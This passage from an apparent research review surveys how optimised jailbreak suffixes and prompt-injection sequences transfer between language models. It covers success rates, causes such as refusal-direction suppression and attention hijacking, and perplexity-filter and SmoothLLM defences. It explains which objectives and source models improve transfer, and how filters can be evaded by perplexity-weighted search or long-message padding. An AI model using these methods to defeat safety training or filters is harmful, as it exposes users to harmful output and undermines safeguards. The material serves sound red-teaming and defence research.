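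Preference optimisation may not be what made the six models resistant. Meta and Google had also had people search some of these models for weaknesses, and then made those models safer. To isolate the effect of the training method, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one with preference optimisation and one with ordinary fine-tuning. Direct attacks succeeded on both about equally often. The researchers suggest that the small model or the limited data may have weakened the preference training, so the comparison doesn't settle the cause.

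Another of their experiments shows that refusing plain requests is poor evidence that a model will resist optimised suffixes. They fine-tuned a base Llama 2 model on responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the copy became almost as good at refusing plain requests as models with preference training. But within 100 steps, a direct search found suffixes that raised the copy's rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points, while the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat did not rise.

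Meade and colleagues also used the six resistant models as source models, and the resulting suffixes did not transfer consistently either. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not work on Llama-2-13B-Chat, or vice versa. However, many of these searches had failed on the source model, so they provide little evidence about transfer. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, a direct attack raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 points on average.

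*Beyond Suffixes* compares five models of about 7 billion parameters on 100 AdvBench requests, using each model as both source and attacked model. GPT-4 judged the responses. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the success rate with the tokens at the end of the prompt. The second is the share of requests for which the same tokens work at either the end or the beginning.

| Source model | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
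|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11% / 12% | 0% / 0% | 33% / 39% | 0% / 0% | 25% / 61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19% / 27% | 45% / 46% | 34% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 52% |
| Mistral | 11% / 13% | 1% / 1% | 94% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 19% / 63% |
| Llama 2 | 20% / 25% | 4% / 5% | 44% / 59% | 40% / 41% | 24% / 73% |
| Vicuna | 10% / 12% | 1% / 1% | 34% / 44% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% |

Success rates vary much more with the model attacked than with the model the sequence was optimised on. Under the more generous rule for judging success, suffixes optimised on other models succeeded on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna, depending on the source model, and on no requests to Llama 2. Sequences optimised for the front of the prompt gave similar results, succeeding on at most 1% of requests to Llama 2.

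Transfer also depends on direction. Llama 2 Chat and this version of Vicuna started from the same pretrained weights and use the same tokenizer. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna 24% of the time when placed at the end of the prompt, but none optimised on Vicuna worked on Llama 2. Shared pretrained weights and a shared tokenizer are therefore not enough for transfer, and the attacked model's safety training also seems to matter.

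Suffixes optimised on Qwen2.5 succeeded on DeepSeek 27% of the time under the more generous rule, compared with 12% for suffixes optimised on DeepSeek itself. Optimising directly on DeepSeek therefore missed working suffixes for some requests.

Trying both positions raised the rate on Vicuna by up to 49 percentage points. Some of this gain may not be transfer, because Vicuna sometimes complies without any adversarial tokens. In HarmBench, it answered 21.5% of plain requests. Trying a second position gives it another chance to comply in this way.

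### From one model family to another

Hofer and colleagues tested transfer to much newer models, but they used prompt injection, hiding the sequences in material an agent would read, such as emails or bank statements. Each sequence had 15 optimised tokens on either side of a plainly worded instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the instruction, for example by sending an unauthorised email. A program checked this, so the results do not depend on a judge's opinion of the text.

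The source model was Qwen3-4B. The researchers used 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's instruction, and transferred only sequences that had worked on the source model at least once.

| Attacked model | Sequence for one task | Universal sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
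| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The sequences kept about a third to three quarters of their success within the Qwen family, even on models with more than 50 times as many parameters as the source model. They nearly always failed on models outside the family, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception. Universal sequences were less successful than single-task ones on the source model but more successful on each of the larger Qwen models and on Gemini. Optimising them for many tasks may have kept them from depending on details of the source model.

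The optimised tokens may not account for all of the transfer within the family. Without them, the plain instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in one of the four kinds of environment, 20% in another, and almost never in the other two.

The failures on GPT-5 are also weak evidence about transfer. When Hofer and colleagues used TAP to attack GPT-5 directly, it succeeded only 4.7% of the time. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details instead of acting, which stopped the attack regardless of the sequence. Since even prompts developed on GPT-5 rarely worked, a low success rate for transferred ones is unsurprising. The study also used only one source model, and notes that searching on several might improve transfer between families.

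Sequences do not always transfer between models of the same family. In 2023, suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, whereas Meade and colleagues found no transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. Part of the difference between the Qwen3 and Llama 2 results comes from selecting only sequences that worked on the source model. The attacks also had different aims, since those on Llama 2 had to make it answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse, while those on the Qwen agents had to make them follow an instruction from the wrong person.

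### Objectives that transfer better

Two studies from 2025 suggest that earlier searches missed many sequences that transfer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, attribute this to the usual target response. The search has to make the model change its usual opening and also match every later token of the target, including punctuation unrelated to whether the model complies. The resulting sequence is fitted to one model's way of writing, which other models may not share.

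In the new attack, the prompt openly asked for the desired opening, so the optimised tokens no longer had to produce it by themselves, and the loss no longer included the later target tokens. Both the original and the new attack used Llama 3 8B as the source model. The table gives the average of three runs on HarmBench's 200 standard requests.

| Attacked model | GCG | GCG with loosened target |
|---|---|---|
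| Llama 3 8B (source) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Average without the source | 18.4% | 50.3% |

The average combines two groups of models with very different results. On Qwen2, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Yi, the mean success rate rose from 30% to 77%. On Llama 2, GPT-4 and Gemma, it rose from 3% to 15%. A set with more models from the second group would have had a much lower average. With Llama 2 as the source, the new attack had about the same average success rate, 49.9%, but succeeded on only 5.2% of requests to Llama 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that sequences transfer well to models with weaker defences than the source, and much less well to models with equal or stronger defences.

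Most of the average gain came from asking for the opening in the prompt, which alone raised the average to 44.8%. Ignoring the later target tokens as well made no difference on Qwen2 but raised the rate on Llama 2 from 4.7% to 21.0%. This fits the idea that matching fine details of the target makes a sequence specific to the model it was optimised on, and that this matters most when transferring to well-defended models. Some of the improvement may come from the request for a particular opening and not from the optimised tokens, because any model can process an ordinary sentence, though commercial models rarely followed such an instruction by itself in 2023.

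In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that GCG sequences optimised on one model and one request already worked on other requests and other models. This challenges the assumption that transfer requires optimising on many requests and models. They then built an attack, IRIS, by adding a term to the objective that suppresses the source model's internal refusal mechanism. IRIS succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-3.5, 76% to GPT-4o, 48% to o1-preview, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model.

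These are high rates for models from 2024 and early 2025, including several that reason before they answer, so refusal training and reasoning did not by themselves prevent transfer. The results don't contradict the finding that GCG suffixes transfer inconsistently, because IRIS changes the objective. Meade and colleagues also noted that sequences that transfer to the resistant models might exist even though GCG did not reliably find them. The danger of a single IRIS sequence depends on how many sequences the attacker can try for each request.

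### One sequence or a hundred

The effect of repeated tries is clearest in *SALSA*, where Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small network to write new suffixes resembling 1,686 that GCG had produced on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They combined finished suffixes instead of gradients, so the source models did not need to share a tokenizer. For each of 100 AdvBench requests, they sampled 100 suffixes from the network and counted a success if any of them worked.

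Under this rule, SALSA succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% of requests to GPT-4o. It also succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B, three fairly recent open models on which none of the suffixes were optimised. Only Llama-3.2-3B belongs to the same family as a source model. Transfer between families therefore looks common even among newer models when each request gets 100 tries.

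A single suffix was far weaker. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the success rate depended on the number of suffixes as follows:

| Suffixes per request | 1 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ASR | 5% | 48% | 73% | 84% | 96% |
| Expected if each try independently succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 54% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

The measured rates stay close to what independent tries with a 5% chance of success would give. The generator therefore seems to produce many suffixes that each work occasionally on this model, rather than a few that work reliably. Measuring how much the suffixes add would also require sending each request 100 times without one. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, between 50% and 100% of AdvBench requests succeeded, depending on the judge.

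The choice of source models also mattered. Drawing 100 stored suffixes at random for each request, without training a generator, succeeded on 32% of requests to GPT-4o. AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier generator, succeeded on 1% after training on suffixes from Llama 2, and on 22% when its training data also included suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco. Rajput and Subramanyam conclude that a varied collection of suffixes explains much of SALSA's success, and that the generator adds the rest, raising the rate from 32% to 45%. With 100 requests, that increase is barely larger than chance could produce.

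### Comparing the rates for OpenAI's models

Most of these studies include OpenAI's older chatbots, which makes it possible to separate the reasons for the different rates. The table also includes TAO, which Xu and colleagues tested with one universal suffix optimised on Vicuna-7B.

| Attacked model | Attack | Rule | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GCG, 2023 | One suffix | 47.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | GCG, 2023 | Any of 4 suffixes | 86.6% |
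| GPT-3.5 | TAO | One suffix | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | SALSA | Any of 100 suffixes | 99% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GCG, 2023 | One suffix | 34.5% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GCG, 2023 | Any of 4 suffixes | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | GCG with loosened target | One sequence | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | TAO | One suffix | 8% |
| GPT-4o | SALSA | Any of 100 suffixes | 45% |

GPT-3.5 was vulnerable in every study. Results on GPT-4 depended strongly on the version. The 2023 suffixes worked on more than a third of requests to the March version, whereas ordinary GCG succeeded 5.8% of the time on the November version in Yang and colleagues' tests and 0% on GPT-4 Turbo in Xu and colleagues' tests. No attack that Xu and colleagues tested exceeded 6% on Google's Gemini 1.5 or Gemini 2, although TAO reached 82% on GPT-3.5 with the same suffix.

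Commercial developers may have acted on the published attack. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about it before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. But the later studies computed new sequences, so blocking the published ones would not explain the lower rates. Broader changes in safety training or filtering are a more likely explanation, though outsiders can't see which changes OpenAI made.

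GPT-4o's published total is higher, but it doesn't show whether the model was more or less vulnerable to a single suffix than GPT-4 Turbo. A 45% success rate over 100 tries would correspond to only 0.6% for one suffix if every request had the same chance on each try. The rate for one suffix could be much higher if some requests nearly always succeed and others never do.

Which model looks more vulnerable can depend on the requests. Yang and colleagues tried their HarmBench sequences on two other sets of requests without running a new search. On requests based on government and company policies, the success rate was 85.2% for GPT-3.5 and 59.4% for GPT-4. On a collection of harmful questions from online platforms, it was 10.9% for GPT-3.5 and 15.4% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 therefore looks slightly less vulnerable than GPT-4 on the online questions, although it looks far more vulnerable on HarmBench.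 GPT-4 might have answered some of the policy requests without an adversarial sequence, since ordinary GCG succeeded on 28.1% of them.

The choice of source models has a separate effect on success rates, and this effect differs between attacked models. Adding suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco raised the success rate of AmpleGCG-Plus on GPT-4o from 1% to 22% with the number of tries unchanged. Among the sources Zou and colleagues compared in 2023, LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, rather than ChatGPT's, gave the highest average transfer rate. A low rate from a single source, such as Qwen3-4B in the agent study, therefore does not rule out that sequences from another source would have worked.

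## Why some sequences transfer and others do not

Researchers can look for the cause of transfer in open models by measuring how a suffix changes the computation. They have proposed explanations based on the model's internal signal for refusal, the similarity between two models' representations, the attention a suffix receives and the models' shared training history.

### The refusal direction

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents each token by a list of numbers called an activation. The refusal direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones:

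$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) take these activations at the prompt's last token, in the layer where the direction most affects the model's behaviour. They build on earlier experiments showing that the direction helps to cause refusals. Subtracting it from the activations made models refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

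Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful requests have activations (2, 1) and (2, 3), and two harmless ones have (0, 2) and (2, 2). The averages are (2, 2) and (1, 2), and the refusal direction is their difference, (1, 0). The first coordinate therefore measures how strongly a prompt activates refusal.

Another request starts at (2, 2), and the model refuses it. One suffix moves it to (0.5, 2), a push of 1.5 against the refusal direction. A second suffix moves it to (2, 5), a sideways shift of 3 that leaves the refusal signal unchanged. A third moves it to (1, 3), a push of 1 and a sideways shift of 1.

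### Which measurements predict success

Ball and colleagues used GCG to optimise 100 suffixes for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, with different random seeds. They did this on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then analysed how each suffix performed on the other 99 requests, a total of 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. Llama-3-70B judged the responses, and a person who checked 2,000 of them agreed with its verdict on 98.65%.

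Most of the study concerns transfer between requests on one model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others.

If $a$ is the activation for the request alone and $a'$ the activation with the suffix added, the researchers measured:

- **Initial refusal signal:** $s=\langle a,v\rangle$, the dot product of the request's activation with the refusal direction.
- **Push:** $\Delta=\langle a,v\rangle-\langle a',v\rangle$, the fall in that signal when the suffix is added.
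- **Sideways shift:** $\delta$, the length of the part of $a'-a$ that is perpendicular to $v$.

They then fitted a logistic regression for the probability $p$ that the suffix works on the request:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1 s+\beta_2\Delta+\beta_3\delta+\dots$$

The omitted terms are products of pairs of measurements and a separate baseline for each request and each suffix. The baselines account for the fact that results sharing a request or a suffix are not independent. Each measurement is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so a coefficient of 1 means that a one-standard-deviation increase multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 if the other measurements are average. An asterisk in the table marks a coefficient that is not statistically significant.

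| Measurement | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial refusal signal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* | −1.26 | −1.64* |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99* |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59* |

Within each model, sequences with a stronger push were more likely to succeed. One extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and 3 on Llama 3.2. The sideways shift had a smaller effect, which differed in sign between models, perhaps because $\delta$ measures how far the activation moved but not in which of thousands of possible directions. The regression explained 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

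Much of this pattern would appear if success depended only on $s-\Delta$, the refusal signal that remains after the suffix is added. A higher initial signal $s$ would then make success less likely, and a stronger push $\Delta$ would make it more likely, as the table shows. The signal unsurprisingly predicts refusal, since the model computes it just before it starts to answer. The regression does not explain why some suffixes reduce the signal more than others.

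The large coefficient for the initial signal on Vicuna (−4.85) may partly reflect ordinary compliance instead of transfer. Vicuna answers some of the 100 requests without any suffix, and the 990,000 combinations include those requests.

Similarity of meaning between requests mattered much less. Ball and colleagues compared the request used to optimise each suffix with the request it was tried on, using both the model's own activations and a separate program that represents sentences as vectors. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, so a suffix is only slightly more likely to work on a related request than on an unrelated one.

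Suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned model. Push also predicted which of the Llama 3.2 suffixes worked on Qwen. So few attacks transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that the regression found no reliable effects. Yang and colleagues had also found that sequences transfer best to models with weaker defences than the source. One possible reason is that a suffix able to overcome Llama 3.2's refusals pushes harder than is needed on Qwen. The regressions can't test this, because each compares results on only one attacked model.

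### Changing the refusal signal

Ball and colleagues also ran two interventions. In the first, they used Vicuna to rephrase each request ten times. Versions with a weaker refusal signal were easier to attack, but the correlation between the change in signal and the change in success rate was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Some versions also turned the request into a hypothetical scenario, which could help an attack in ways other than weakening the signal.

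In the second, they changed GCG's loss to reward suffixes for pushing against the refusal direction on Llama 3.2. They optimised 100 suffixes for each of 20 requests and tried every suffix on all 20. The success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% with the best of six weights for the new term, but fell below 1.38% with two of the others. In a smaller test, rewarding a sideways shift raised the rate from 1.45% (29 successes) to 2.65% (53 successes) at best. The push seems to contribute to success, but adding more of it does not produce a reliable suffix.

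These interventions tested only transfer between requests. IRIS, the attack by Huang and colleagues that suppresses the source model's refusal mechanism, provides better evidence for transfer between models because its sequences also worked on several commercial models.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which broke activations into many separate features, provides similar evidence. Features linked to refusal changed little when a reworded request failed to get past a refusal. Features linked to harm behaved differently in the two models tested, so a suppressed refusal signal may be more consistent across models than their representation of harm.

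### Similar representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether a suffix that weakens refusal in one model is more likely to have a comparable effect in another when the two models represent ordinary prompts in similar ways. They compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

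To measure similarity, they gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activation at the last token, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbour links in two models, their similarity is

$$\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|},$$

the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. Suppose model A's two nearest neighbours of "Will it rain?" are "Is it windy?" and "Do I need a coat?", while model B's are "Is it windy?" and "When is high tide?". The models share one link out of three, so the similarity for this prompt is 0.33. Rotating or rescaling all of one model's activations would not change the result. The models can also have activations of different lengths.

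Angell and colleagues then applied 33 published jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten responses to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts from every model. They defined a prompt's strength on the source model as the average score the StrongREJECT judge gave its responses. A prompt succeeded on the attacked model if at least one response scored 0.5 or higher.

The measure used for each of the 380 ordered pairs of source and attacked models was the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the attacked model had been stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 would mean that strength on the source model did not predict success on the attacked model. No pair of highly similar models had a low value, though some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Similarity and this value were more closely related among models with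 at least 14 billion parameters.

This part of the study is correlational. Similar models often come from the same developer and may share training data, a tokenizer and safety methods, any of which could make the same prompts work on both. The researchers also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look stronger than it is. For each pair of models, they averaged the results for transfer in the two directions. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why Llama 3.2's suffixes worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2.

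### Making two models more similar

To test cause and effect, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair, the student, to imitate the other, the teacher. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, and on its own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained to imitate Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

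After this training, prompts that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher. The prompts and the teacher had not changed, so a prompt's strength on the student had become a better predictor of its success on the teacher. The researchers then used GCG to optimise new suffixes on each student before and after training, targeting an answer that the trained student gave when its refusal direction was removed. In all three pairs, the suffixes optimised after training transferred better than those optimised before it.

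This is direct evidence that making a source model more like the attacked model can increase the transfer of optimised sequences. It is less clear that similar activations are responsible. A student trained on its teacher's answers may also learn to begin and phrase its responses as the teacher does, which could help a suffix optimised for a particular opening. Training another student on a third model's answers would help to separate the effect of imitating the teacher from that of extra training. Transfer also did not rise in step with the measured similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest this may be because they measured only one layer.

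### Text can transfer when activations do not match

A text suffix can transfer between two models that arrange their activations differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* with two networks that always give the same output for the same input, although one network's activations are a rotated version of the other's. Any change to the input therefore affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same vector directly to both networks' activations, it can affect their outputs differently, because the activations are rotated relative to each other.

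For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the attack's average effect on the second network, ignoring its sign, is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of its effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%. Half the time, the effect is in the opposite direction to the one intended.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in real models. They optimised prefixes of 80 continuous vectors, which a model receives in place of token embeddings. These prefixes rarely worked on independently developed models, but often transferred between 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Activations for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between these versions and below 0.05 between independent models.

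They also used GCG to optimise text suffixes on pairs of models that accept images and text, then tested the suffixes on 14 other models using text alone. The same suffix could succeed on 0% of requests to one model and 100% of requests to another. Suffixes seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model as one of the pair they were optimised on. Some successful suffixes produced harmful answers that did not resemble the target response, so they seem to have done more than force its opening words.

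These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues, whose measure ignores rotations and compares only which prompts lie close together. Independent models can have very different activations for a prompt but still place it near the same neighbours.

### How a suffix captures attention

Neither a push against refusal nor a similarity score shows how the suffix affects the model's response. Language models use attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Through attention, the chat template's final control tokens, just before the response, take in information from both the request and the suffix.

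Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied this step in Gemma 2 2B. They used GCG to optimise 1,200 suffixes, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. They call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality.

The researchers first took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the final template tokens, which made nearly all of them fail. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally. Even when the researchers wrote an affirmative opening into the response, blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens still made most attacks fail for most suffixes, so the suffix does more than produce that opening.

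They also ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs, each made up of a failed and a successful attack on the same request. Copying only the attention output at the few template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

To measure how much of that information comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues define a dominance score:

$$D=\frac{\langle y_{\text{suffix}},y\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

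Here $y$ is the total attention output at the last template token and $y_{\text{suffix}}$ is the part that comes from the suffix. Suppose the total is (4, 0), with (3, 1) from the suffix and (1, −1) from the request. The suffix's score is 12/16 = 0.75, and the request's is 4/16 = 0.25.

GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, including handwritten instructions to comply. In some layers, the suffix supplied almost all of the attention output while the request's contribution nearly disappeared, an effect the researchers call hijacking.

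Among 350 suffixes, hijacking in layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality. The relationship held even when hijacking was measured only in attacks that the model refused, so it is not just a by-product of successful attacks. But the correlation is moderate, so many suffixes with similar hijacking scores must differ in universality.

Two further interventions support a causal role. The first added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix, while still optimising each suffix on one request. The second left the suffixes unchanged and cut the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by 90%.

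| Model | Universality with GCG | Universality with attention reward | ASR before weakening | ASR after weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |

The gain in universality on Qwen is small compared with the variation between runs, but the other two gains are larger. The weakening tests used a chosen mix of suffixes with different success rates, so 60.0% is not a typical success rate for GCG. Weakening these contributions lowered scores on two tests of general ability by only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points, so it did not stop the attacks simply by disabling the model.

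In these experiments, universality means that a suffix works across different requests to the same model. A suffix could capture attention on its source model but not on another, so the results explain transfer between models only if the same tokens attract attention in both.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects this account to the refusal direction. An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionate attention from later tokens, as punctuation and template tokens often do. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks. Strengthening their influence increased attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. The sinks changed activations along the refusal direction, and these changes added up across layers to suppress the refusal signal. Attention thus appears to be how a suffix produces the push that Ball and colleagues measured.

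### The older explanation from training lineage

Before these studies, Zou and colleagues had suggested that their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna, a source model, had been trained on ChatGPT's responses. In image recognition, attacks often transfer better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between independent models. The researchers proposed training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether transfer to those models would improve.

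Their own data gave the lineage hypothesis only mixed support. The better Vicuna suffix succeeded about equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although Vicuna's training data came from GPT-3.5. The high transfer rate from LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs is an average over several commercial models, so it doesn't show whether the suffixes worked especially well on Claude, as the hypothesis would require.

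Angell and colleagues ran an experiment close to the proposed test, but with open models. The student models learned only from harmless answers, yet they still became better sources for attacks on their teachers. This result makes it plausible that Vicuna's training helped its suffixes transfer to GPT-3.5, though it doesn't show how much of the 2023 success rate came from that training.

Models can also be related through their weights. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied several pretrained models and five fine-tuned versions of each. GCG prompts optimised on the pretrained model behind a fine-tuned version transferred to that version significantly better than prompts optimised on unrelated pretrained models. Chang and colleagues also found closely matching weaknesses in models from the same pretraining run, which supports the idea that models inherit weaknesses.

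Shared weights do not guarantee transfer: suffixes optimised on Vicuna failed on Llama 2 Chat. Llama 2's safety training may have made refusal harder to overcome while leaving some inherited similarities intact. Suffixes also sometimes transfer between models with no known common ancestor, perhaps because models trained on similar text learn similar representations.

### How the explanations fit together

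Most of these explanations describe different stages of one process. Shared training can make two models represent prompts similarly, which makes the same suffix more likely to capture attention in both. This can weaken the refusal signal, but whether the attacked model still refuses also depends on its safety training. That would explain why suffixes can transfer better from one model to another than in reverse, even though similarity is symmetric.

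Researchers have tested several of these links by intervention, but not the whole chain with the same suffixes. A more complete test would measure attention and the refusal signal for each suffix in both the source model and the attacked model. It could then alter the attention in the attacked model to see whether transfer disappeared. Without such a test, researchers cannot rule out that high similarity improves transfer in another way, such as through a shared preference for certain opening words.

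The explanations differ on how much a successful sequence depends on its source model. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations shared across models rather than the quirks of individual models. Their distillation results support a role for shared representations, but overfitting in GCG searches and the many failed transfers show that a sequence can also depend on one model's details.

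### Small models as stand-ins for frontier models

Ball and colleagues measured activations in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and Ben-Tov and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion. Researchers can use such models to show that a mechanism exists, and can intervene on it because they have access to the weights. But experiments on these models cannot establish how often the mechanism works on a current commercial model, which may have different safety training and separate filters.

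Angell and colleagues found that similarity and transfer were more closely related among their larger models. If models' representations also become more alike as they grow, as some researchers hypothesise, small-model results could understate the weaknesses that frontier models share. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot test this on closed models because they cannot measure the activations.

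Transfer results on newer models already differ from those on older ones. *AttnGCG* (2024), an attack that manipulates attention, transferred well to models released before 25 January 2024 but poorly to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, then the latest models. Hofer and colleagues later found almost no transfer from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, although stronger attacks and other source models might have produced more.

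The attention account is also harder to apply to reasoning models. In the models that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied, the answer begins immediately after the template tokens. A model that first writes a long chain of reasoning has many more tokens to return to the original request, so capturing attention at the template may influence its final answer less. IRIS did transfer to reasoning models, but experiments on models that answer immediately can't show whether the attack works the same way in both.

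## Success rates against hardened and filtered models

Some defences block or alter a prompt before the model reads it, and others change the model so that adversarial sequences stop working. Nearly all defences lower GCG's success rate, but how far it falls often depends on whether the attacker adapted the search to the defence. Most also make the model refuse some harmless requests or answer them less well.

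### Perplexity filters

GCG chooses tokens only for their effect on the loss, so its suffixes usually read as gibberish. A language model gives such text a low probability, which a filter can measure as perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a model assigns the words of "Will it rain today" probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The average negative logarithm is 1.51, and the perplexity is 4.5. If the words of "rope seven blue the" have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.01, the average is 6.33 and the perplexity is 562. A filter with a threshold of 100 would block only the second text. But a forbidden request inside a fluent story has a perplexity close to that of the first text, so no threshold separates it from harmless messages.

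A long message can also hide a short suffix. If 16 ordinary tokens with an average of 1.5 come before the gibberish, the perplexity of the whole message is only 12. A windowed filter avoids this by checking short stretches separately.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity filters with and without windows on five older open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, so all AdvBench requests without a suffix passed. The filters caught every prompt with a GCG suffix, except for 1% on one model, which passed the unwindowed filter. The unwindowed filter also blocked 6% of ordinary requests, and the windowed filter blocked 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to reject outright and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence instead.

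They then attacked the filter by adding the prompt's perplexity to GCG's loss. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all the attacks passed the unwindowed filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the suffixes stopped working. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate without a filter from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. An attacker who knows about the filter can do better than ordinary GCG, but with the search algorithms of 2023 it was hard to find suffixes that had low perplexity and also made the model comply.

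### Altering the prompt

GCG's suffixes are also fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, replaced 10% of the characters in each suffix at random, and the success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Their defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels the responses, and the defence returns one whose label matches the majority.

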